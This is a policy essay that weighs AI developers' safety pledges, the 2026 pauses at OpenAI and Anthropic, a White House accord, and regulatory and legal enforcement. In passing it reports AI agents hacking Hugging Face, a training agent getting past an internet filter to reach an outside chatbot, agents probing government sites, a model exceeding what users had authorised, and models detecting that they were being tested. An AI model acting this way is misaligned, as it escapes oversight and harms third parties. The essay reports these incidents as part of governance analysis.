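Judged only by the wording of its policy, Anthropic withdrew its promise rather than breaking it. The old policy let the board approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and as far as is known, Anthropic was not violating a requirement to pause any model at the time. But Anthropic had encouraged people to expect more than the wording guaranteed. Williams and Freund write that the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct that impression. According to them,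 even Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, said the biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause.

Anthropic's promise to pause was least credible if rivals would not stop, because pausing would then have harmed the company most and the escape clause would have allowed it to continue. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, which is one reason the policy change worried them less than it worried others. The promise was more believable if Anthropic had a long lead, since it could have stopped without losing its position, and the new policy keeps a version of the promise for that case.

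The old policy probably did affect Anthropic's behaviour, though less dramatically. Anthropic reports that having to meet ASL-3 led it to develop better filters for dangerous questions about weapons. This is the company's own account, but the filters exist, and it says it introduced the full ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

The same deadline also put pressure on Anthropic to change the wording of its commitment. On 14 May 2025, the same month it introduced ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that a criminal was more likely to get round a model's filters than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal one. Both points are reasonable, but an outsider who saw only that Anthropic had met its standard on time would not have known that it had just made the standard easier to meet.

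### Is an open revision better than a quiet breach?

Williams and Freund consider three options Anthropic had: keep the promise and pause, keep it and rely on the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment a company won't follow in practice.

Outsiders learn more from an open revision than from a quiet breach. They know when the promise changed and can compare the two texts, and a government that was relying on the promise can stop. If Anthropic had kept the old text while privately deciding never to pause, outsiders might have found out only after a dangerous model was in use.

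Anthropic has also disclosed smaller failures to follow its policy. In October 2024 it reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities out of some tests. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that a rushed schedule made the tests worse. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but it had reviewed its own compliance, and its remedy included a more lenient rule.

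Openly revising a promise can leave people with as little protection as breaking it would. A promise protects them only if it is still in force when it is needed and the company then keeps it. If there is a 50% chance that it is still in force and an 80% chance that the company then keeps it, the promise has a 40% chance of working (0.5 × 0.8). Someone who considered only the company's honesty would put the chance at 80%.

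A promise to wait three months before weakening a safeguard would give critics, employees and legislators time to respond, and it could reasonably include an exception for emergencies. Anthropic's old policy required it to publish a new version "before any changes take effect". Since February, it has only had to publish changes "prior to or on" the day they take effect, so it can announce and apply a weaker rule on the same day.

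Anthropic could also have replaced the pause with firmer promises that didn't depend on its rivals. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models. Anthropic instead relied mainly on disclosure, and has since narrowed part of that commitment. Under the February text, all staff with regular clearance had access to unredacted Risk Reports. In July Anthropic changed this to a minimum of 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Other staff with clearance get a lightly redacted version.

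Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. If that happens, the rewrite will have left outsiders with weaker promises from other companies as well as from Anthropic.

### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival made a careless release. It set conditions on public acknowledgement and overall risk, and also promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed and to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

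OpenAI's clause was harder to invoke than the escape clause Anthropic had at the time. OpenAI's required that a rival had already released a dangerous system, while Anthropic's required only that a rival was about to develop one. OpenAI also set a minimum for its weakened safeguards, which Anthropic did not. However, Anthropic promised to press the government for regulation, which OpenAI's conditions did not include.

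The clause still drew criticism, and Fortune (2025) named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among those who responded to it. Anthropic's rewrite came as more of a shock, even though its old promise had been conditional for over a year. This may be partly because Anthropic had put its own clause in a footnote, while OpenAI's was in plain view.

### Google's deleted pledge

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of principles, *AI at Google*, in June 2018, after employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and weapons.

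Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In a post that day, *Responsible AI* (2025), the executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but no longer rules out weapons or surveillance as categories.

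Google's old pledge was unusually easy to check, because a contract to build an AI weapon would have broken it. To show that Google has broken the new principles, a critic would have to argue about what international law requires. Google also didn't tie the change to anything a rival did, so a rival's restraint would not bring the pledge back. Anthropic discussed at length the promise it was dropping, but Google explained its new principles without saying why each of the old bans had to go, so outsiders learned that it wanted more freedom without learning how it meant to use it.

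### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

On 7 August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). On 18 August it announced that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

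OpenAI's training pauses in August are over, and the company began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. The rule in its framework on halting development of Critical models may have required the pauses, but OpenAI didn't classify Astra as Critical until 1 September. The pauses were compulsory only if the rule also covers models that OpenAI hasn't been able to rule out as Critical.

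A second, broader pause followed. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). AP's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) instead linked the pause to agents probing US government websites over the summer.

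OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but it didn't set a date. By 30 November it was citing the competitive harm the pause had caused. This suggests at least some of the work had restarted, but it doesn't establish when, or whether all of it had. The framework's rule on Critical models could have required OpenAI to stop, but the company presented the pause as a response to the incidents, not as the result of reaching a threshold.

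OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's framework may have required this decision too, although its thresholds are based on what a model can do, and the reported problem was how this model behaved. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since released the model or a corrected version.

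### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

Anthropic's pauses were narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company reported that it had halted cybersecurity tests run with outside organisations after the breaches it disclosed in July. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. It is unclear whether all the outside tests have restarted.

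Nothing in Anthropic's policy clearly required either step. The policy requires a delay in two situations, and neither is known to have applied. It also sets no threshold for hacking ability, and the February rewrite had removed an earlier promise to keep assessing that ability. Anthropic acted under a much looser statement, added after the rewrite, that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases its specific promises don't cover.

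These pauses are consistent with Anthropic's argument against pausing while rivals continue. A company that pauses to repair a faulty test can expect to resume in weeks, while one that pauses until no government can steal its models may have no idea when it will resume. Rivals gain far more from the open-ended pause. Still, Anthropic could have promised to pause after a serious incident without promising to pause indefinitely.

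### What the pauses show about intentions

The companies gave something up by pausing, but a company that cared only about its own interests might have paused too. OpenAI's agents had done something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately, and another attack could have brought lawsuits. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The same month, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. A company that ignored its own framework also risked civil penalties under California's Senate Bill 53.

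Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of careful companies and 85% of careless ones would pause after such an attack. An outsider who was 40% confident that a company was careful should be only 43% confident after seeing it pause. Anthropic's decision to halt the type of test that had caused its breaches is also weak evidence, because almost any company would have done so.

OpenAI's two-week pause also seems to have had little effect on its main product. The company released Astra less than four weeks after warning that the model might be Critical. The pause may have delayed later models more, but only OpenAI knows by how much.

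The broader pause in September is better evidence. If the chatbot incident was the main cause, OpenAI stopped a large part of its most advanced work over an escape that isn't known to have hurt anyone. If the probing of government websites was the main cause, OpenAI had a stronger selfish reason to stop.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra may be the most informative of these decisions, because it rested on internal tests that outsiders would probably not have seen. A careless company could have released the model and hoped that users wouldn't notice the problem. If 80% of careful companies but only 40% of careless ones would have held it back, the same outsider should raise the probability that OpenAI is careful from 40% to 57%. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another incident in October would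 have been especially damaging.

Outsiders will learn more from how the companies resume than from the fact that they paused. A company that publishes the test its new safeguards must pass, and stays paused if they fail, gives up control over when it restarts, which a company waiting out bad publicity would want to keep. OpenAI has named only its own confidence as the condition for restarting, which lets it restart whenever it likes.

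The companies' pause commitments depend mainly on how capable a model is, but most of the 2026 pauses began when a model did something it shouldn't have. A developer could promise that if a model gets out of its test environment, the company will stop every run with the same setup until an outside assessor confirms the repair. This promise would be easier to check than a capability threshold. It would also be less likely to leave the company far behind its rivals, because the pause could end once the repair was confirmed.

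## What do the pledges tell governments?

When developers make a voluntary pledge, governments have to decide whether they still need a law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence raises this question directly, because President Trump signed it alongside the companies while his administration was resisting new AI legislation. In the Accord, the companies promised controls to stop their models from breaking into other systems, the kind of incident behind most of the 2026 pauses, but they didn't promise to pause if a model broke into one anyway.

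### What the companies signed

Trump and six executives signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. All of them head their companies except Brockman, who is OpenAI's president and a major political donor. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, was giving the keynote at a company event that day, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), so outsiders can't infer much from his absence.

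Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It is unclear whether anyone asked them to.

The Accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures, and describes four layers of controls and audits. On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met the companies and agreed dates for putting these layers in place. The table combines the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* with the dates that CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement.

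| Layer | What the company should do | Date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum must be |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
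| Outside auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 | What the auditor can see and publish |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Will aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 | What happens if problems remain |

According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" establish these layers, which on its own would be a recommendation to the industry. Republic World writes that they "must", but this is the outlet's word and not a quotation. Near the end, the signatories make their firmest promise. They call the controls and audits critical and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The four layers are therefore a pledge by the six companies and advice to other developers.

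The promise about hacking is stronger than most of those in Anthropic's own policy, because the companies promise to "ensure" a result. If a signatory's model broke into another company's systems, a critic could say the signatory had broken its promise, and the signatory could reply that it had promised only to build controls meant to prevent break-ins. The sentence can be read either way, which matters because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed such incidents before they signed.

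The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can therefore choose an auditor it does other business with, as Anthropic did when it chose Accenture as an embedded evaluator. A board committee may not be very independent either. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him.

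All six companies had to accept the same text, so the Accord can't require much more than the least willing of them would tolerate. A government can treat it as a rough minimum that the industry's leaders accept, but the text doesn't show how much further any one of them would have gone.

### Do the deadlines make the pledge more informative?

The deadlines make some breaches much easier to detect. Before December, a signatory without an outside auditor could say it was still looking for one. From 1 January 2027, a government can ask for the auditor's name, and a company that can't give one has missed a deadline.

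They don't make those breaches more damaging to the company. In the earlier signing example, complying with a pledge cost a careful company 4 and a careless one 15. If the embarrassment of missing a deadline is equivalent to a loss of only 2, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 90% increases the expected loss from 0.2 to 1.8. That is still less than the cost of complying for either company, so neither would comply if it considered only these amounts.

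The firmness of the commitments also varies. According to the White House, the companies "agreed" to form the team and hire the auditor, and "committed" to minimum standards for their controls, but only "will aim" to have the board committee meet. A firm date would have been most useful for the committee, since it is the one layer of oversight that might overrule a chief executive. The December deadline for internal controls is also weak, because a company can meet it by announcing a process for introducing them.

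Some companies had little left to do. Anthropic had already given METR employee-like access, and OpenAI had named four outside assessors in November. Outsiders will learn more from what Meta and xAI do, because both relied mainly on their own staff to check compliance with their 2025 frameworks. Even for them, a missed deadline would reveal more than a met one, because companies of this size can easily afford an auditor.

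The dates show only whether the teams, auditors and committees exist. A committee could meet once in January, be told there are no problems and do nothing more. To find out whether the layers work, the task force would need to see the minimum standards, the auditors' terms of access and a list of problems the companies have found but not fixed. It could ask for all of these without new legislation, but the companies could refuse.

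### Self-policing or a substitute for law?

Trump praised the Accord as "tremendous self-policing" and compared it to a constitution. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, more modestly called it a statement of principles and voluntary commitments that "sets forth expectations", according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

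Self-policing has advantages because developers understand their systems better than legislators do and can change their controls within days of an incident. But a company that polices itself also decides how much delay to accept for the sake of safety. The Accord's outside auditors would reduce this problem only if they had enough access and were free to report what they found.

Critics regard such agreements as a poor substitute for law. According to Basu, the Accord formalises self-regulation as Washington's response to the year's safety failures. Baker Botts reports that some commentators questioned how strict and clear the controls are. Ten days before the signing, Nick Rowley, a lawyer suing four AI companies, warned of disaster if the public allowed "private self-serving agreements" between profit-seeking companies to control AI safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit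 says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

The Accord probably did not stop Trump from supporting a law, because his administration had already rejected calls for sweeping legislation. It may still help opponents of regulation, who can now argue that the companies are dealing with the problem. Pledges may also affect how much regulation the public wants. Crowell & Moring contrast the Accord with Trump's June order on examining models before release, and see the White House as moving towards a lighter approach while concern about safety was growing.

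The 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulation replaced them. The Accord's signatories promise to act whether or not a law requires it, and add that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring read this as falling short of support for legislation now. But a signatory that has promised to carry out the four layers anyway would find it awkward to argue later that they are unworkable as law.

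Congress may soon test this, as it is considering the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring say the bill shares many of the Accord's principles, including strong risk management and independent evaluation. If a signatory lobbied against provisions that closely matched its own promises, the government would learn more from that than from the signature. But the company could legitimately object to the penalties or to details the Accord leaves out, so officials would need to ask which words it wanted to change.

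### Could the Accord keep smaller rivals out?

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that create an anti-competitive "moat", Baker Botts reports. He was talking about regulation in general, but the Accord might help create such a moat, because six large companies will meet regularly to write standards and best practices, and legislators may later apply those standards to everyone.

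Safety requirements often have fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose an outside audit costs $5 million a year. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while one with $50 million would spend 10%. Requiring the audit may still be justified if both companies' models are equally dangerous, but if the small company's models are much weaker, the requirement mainly protects the large company from competition.

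The second outcome is more likely if legislators copy the Accord's broad wording unchanged. Crowell & Moring note that the text purports to represent companies "training and deploying frontier models". Few companies train such models, but far more deploy them, for example by building a product on an OpenAI model. Legislators can avoid much of the problem by setting a size threshold, as California did in Senate Bill 53, which reserves the heaviest duties for large frontier developers.

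In August, before the Accord, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others over the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller labs were unhappy that the resulting rulebook was not public. Their complaint supports part of Ferguson's concern, since a company that can't read a standard can't easily object to it or prepare to meet it. The Accord is public, but the standards its signatories write at their meetings may not be.

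### What it means that signatories had asked for laws

Two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had called for binding rules before they signed. On 2 June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would build national rules from recent and pending state laws, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). On 9 September it called for mandatory national regulation, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026). Anthropic's Amodei had spent September urging government to help slow AI down, and he told reporters at the signing that the Accord was only "a start". Both companies called for tighter rules again on 30 November, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026).

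A company can want a law and sign a weaker promise in the meantime without contradicting itself. But these companies' requests for a law make it harder for the White House to claim that the industry considers the Accord sufficient. They also suggest that the Accord reflects what the administration and the more reluctant companies would accept, rather than the most that Anthropic and OpenAI were prepared to promise.

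The requests are only modest evidence that the two companies want strict regulation. A company risks little by asking for a law when the president opposes one. A national law modelled on state laws would also add few requirements for a company that already has to obey those laws, and might save it from following several different sets of rules. A request is stronger evidence when it includes a requirement that the company doesn't currently meet. Amodei's November proposal comes closer to this because it would let the government or licensed outsiders block Anthropic's models.

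Ferguson's suspicion is hard to rule out, because a sincere company and one that wants to burden its rivals might ask for the same law. Officials could look at whom the law would burden most. A rule that applies only to highly capable models, or requires the largest developers to pay for audits, burdens the companies that asked for it more than their small competitors.

### How deception law can make a pledge enforceable

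The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it normally has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and was important enough to affect their choices. Deception would be easy to prove if a signatory announced an independent audit it had never commissioned. It would be harder to prove if a signatory promised an audit and then ran late, since a company can make a promise sincerely and later fail to keep it.

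The companies may have made the FTC's task easier by writing that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in their technology. They would now struggle to argue that the promise had nothing to do with selling products. The FTC has pursued broken promises before. In 2012 it finalised an order against Facebook over misleading claims about privacy, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. Large penalties often come only after a company has broken such an order.

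On 30 September, a day after the Accord was signed, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies for possible harm to consumers. The investigation had begun over the summer, so the Accord didn't cause it. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The demands covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. With these records, the FTC can compare what a company knew about its models with what it told customers.

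On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but didn't name the companies. METR, which investigated incidents for Anthropic and OpenAI, is also part of the inquiry. By 4 November the FTC had not announced formal action against either developer or given a date for the testimony.

Ferguson seems unlikely to use the investigation to slow AI development. According to ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*, he said in September that there were already plenty of laws to govern AI, and an unnamed FTC official said that the agency wasn't telling the companies to stop. But he is also a vice chair of the administration's AI task force, which has told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. A signatory that ignores the Accord's deadlines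 risks annoying an official who can demand its internal documents. This gives the Accord some informal force, though how much depends on what Ferguson and the president want at the time.

States can use their own consumer protection laws to challenge companies' safety claims. On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI, mainly over harm to children and other users. They also alleged that the company had misled people into thinking ChatGPT underwent adequate safety testing, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. The cases don't rest on the Accord, but a ruling on what counts as adequate testing could affect how carefully companies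 word later pledges.

Deception law can also encourage companies to make vague promises, because a prosecutor can check whether an audit happened by a named date but can check almost nothing about a promise to take safety seriously. Governments that want precise promises therefore need to reward them or require them by law.

### State and European duties

California's Senate Bill 53 offers a more direct route because it requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. The state can therefore enforce a voluntary promise once a company writes it into its framework. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The White House could ask the Accord's signatories to add the four layers to their frameworks, which would bring them under the California law.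 A company could still remove the layers later, but it would have to publish and explain the change.

Other states are adding similar duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Illinois has gone further with Senate Bill 315, which requires safety audits. Crowell & Moring report that California passed laws in October to create a process for validating AI auditors. That process could eventually help settle which auditors count as independent, which the Accord leaves to the companies to decide.

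In the European Union, a developer that signs the Code of Practice and then stops following it loses a convenient way to show that it complies with the AI Act, but it still has its legal duties under the Act. The European Commission can then ask for other evidence of compliance and fine the developer if it has broken the law.

The Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI in October about the break-ins their models had carried out. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that it may open formal investigations in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. The Act's exemptions for research are one difficulty, although the sources said that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

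The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual sales, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. Senate Bill 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, or 0.002% of the same company's sales. This fine is too small to deter such a company by itself, but a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules could lead to lawsuits and lost contracts.

### Can rivals lawfully agree to slow down?

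Some promises work only if rivals make them together, and American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between AI companies "or at least" enabled them, with a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start providing assurance about safety. The Accord's reported terms don't include the waiver Amodei suggested. The companies did agree to meet regularly with the president's approval, but Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

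On 18 September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which made subscriptions to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini less valuable. They hope to represent subscribers across the country. No ruling is known as of early December.

The plaintiffs rely mainly on the events of 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's essay. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they also cite the Pacing letter, in which employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The letter is awkward evidence for them because its signatories asked the government to act. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI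 and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation.

To win, the plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that they reached similar opinions. The public statements alone look like weak evidence of a deal to hold back products, since Musk promised nothing and Altman's clearest promise concerned evaluators. Private messages that set out a schedule for slowing down would be much stronger evidence.

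The plaintiffs don't object if a company slows down on its own. Most of the Accord avoids their objection, since each signatory promises controls, audits and oversight for its own models. A joint testing standard would probably be easier to defend than an agreement to delay new models for six months, because customers might benefit from the standard without losing a choice of products. The companies have a legal reason to leave pacing out of the Accord, so a government shouldn't assume from the omission that none of them wants to slow down.

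A waiver from the administration might not protect the companies either, because a federal agency's promise not to bring a case doesn't stop private plaintiffs such as these subscribers from suing. Congress could create an exemption for safety agreements. It could also require every frontier developer to meet the same conditions before training or releasing a more capable model, which would give the companies much less need to agree on a pace among themselves.

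## What do the pledges tell investors and the public?

Governments can demand a company's internal records, but investors and the public mostly depend on what it chooses to publish. Investors gained a better source in October 2026, when Anthropic published its prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to investors before first selling shares to the public. Buyers can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had more reason to be careful there than in an essay or a pledge.

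### Lower risk or later products?

The same pledge can be good or bad news for shareholders, depending on how much the promised safeguard costs in lost sales. Suppose, hypothetically, that a serious accident would cost a developer $40 billion in lawsuits and lost business, and that the safeguard would cut the chance of one in the next year from 10% to 4%. The safeguard would then be worth $2.4 billion to shareholders (0.06 × $40 billion). They would benefit from the pledge if the safeguard delayed the next model by a month and cost $1 billion in sales, but not if it delayed the model by three months and cost $3 billion.

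This calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. Shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares, so an accident that bankrupted the company would cost them the same whether it did $1 trillion or $10 trillion of damage. Investors therefore have too little reason to value promises about catastrophic risks, which are the subject of most pledges. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), the investment analyst Trevor Noren considered whether misbehaving models would keep Anthropic from growing a more immediate question for investors.

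Investors also have a stake in rival companies' pledges. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An Anthropic shareholder would benefit if OpenAI delayed a dangerous model, without bearing the financial loss from the delay. Investors in each company may therefore want its rivals to make strict pledges.

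### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June and filed a public version on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). Risks take up 93 of the public version's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks in its own prospectus, according to Wang and Soni (2026). Their article, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, describes a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw in September.

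The number of pages is weak evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes the risks. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks before they go public. Investors may sue a company that leaves out a risk but have little reason to sue one that overstates it, so lawyers tend to include everything.

The wording is more useful. The table compares Anthropic's public statements, including its Responsible Scaling Policy, with what it told investors.

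| Subject | To the public | To investors |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of development | "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, September) | A "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is "inherent" to staying at the frontier (draft) |
| Safeguards | Anthropic will maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological weapons | It cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate |
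| Testing | Anthropic publishes regular reports on how dangerous its models are | Models may notice that they are being tested, a "significant limitation" on assessing their safety (draft) |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained | AI may progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" |

The statements in the two columns are compatible. Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic can maintain its filters without being sure they will work. But someone who read only the public statement on pace could easily expect Anthropic to release models less often, while an investor who read the draft would not. Wang and Soni point out that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay.

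In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the public filing that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. He also thought the company had played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Its promises to delay apply to models that can automate AI research, so they could restrain the part of the business it described to investors as essential.

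In the draft, Anthropic also called its safety work "resource-intensive" and the returns unclear, but said it believed "the market will reward" trustworthy AI. It did not disclose how much it spends on this work. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic had said elsewhere in September that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. A single week is weak evidence of a company's priorities, but Anthropic could publish the same measure again.

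Anthropic's prospectus contains some evidence that its public positions on safety harm its business. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report based on Politico's, the company warned that these positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and unfavourable treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions that affect its staff. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow some offensive uses of its models. A company that only wanted to please investors could have avoided that dispute. But the dispute arose because Anthropic refused a customer, and a general promise to be careful would probably not have provoked the same reaction.

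Shareholders have limited power to make Anthropic drop an expensive pledge. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this structure could lead some investors to value the company less. Mowshowitz adds that the founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Outside investors can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders on these matters. They also can't force Anthropic to keep a pledge unless a court decides that the company misled them.

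### Which promises can shareholders sue over?

American securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about facts a reasonable investor would consider important. Courts treat some statements, known as puffery, as too vague to rely on. "We are deeply committed to safety" is probably puffery, but "An outside team tested this model before we released it" is a factual claim that a shareholder can prove false.

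The health insurer Cigna told investors that it had established policies and procedures to comply with the rules for government health programmes, and it praised integrity in its code of ethics. Regulators then found serious failures and barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers, and its share price fell. Shareholders sued, but in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of their case because the statements were too generic to mislead a reasonable investor. The court also thought that Cigna's description of the rules as complicated and changing suggested caution rather than confidence. Cigna's defence would have been much weaker if it had claimed to have passed a particular inspection that it had failed.

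The shareholders in that case relied partly on a code of ethics, which is mainly a document for staff. Shareholders of a listed AI developer could likewise cite its safety framework or a blog post in a lawsuit, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer general wording in those documents too. Anthropic (2025), for example, introduced its Transparency Hub as information about how it was "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. The phrase combines a factual claim with an aspiration, and readers can't tell which commitments each one covers.

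Companies can also protect themselves with warnings. A 1995 law shields many statements about a listed company's plans if meaningful warnings accompany them. The law doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, so Anthropic has more legal protection for promises it makes now than for those in its prospectus.

Describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already come true. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in a quarterly report that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court in San Francisco allowed shareholders to pursue their claim over that report for this reason.

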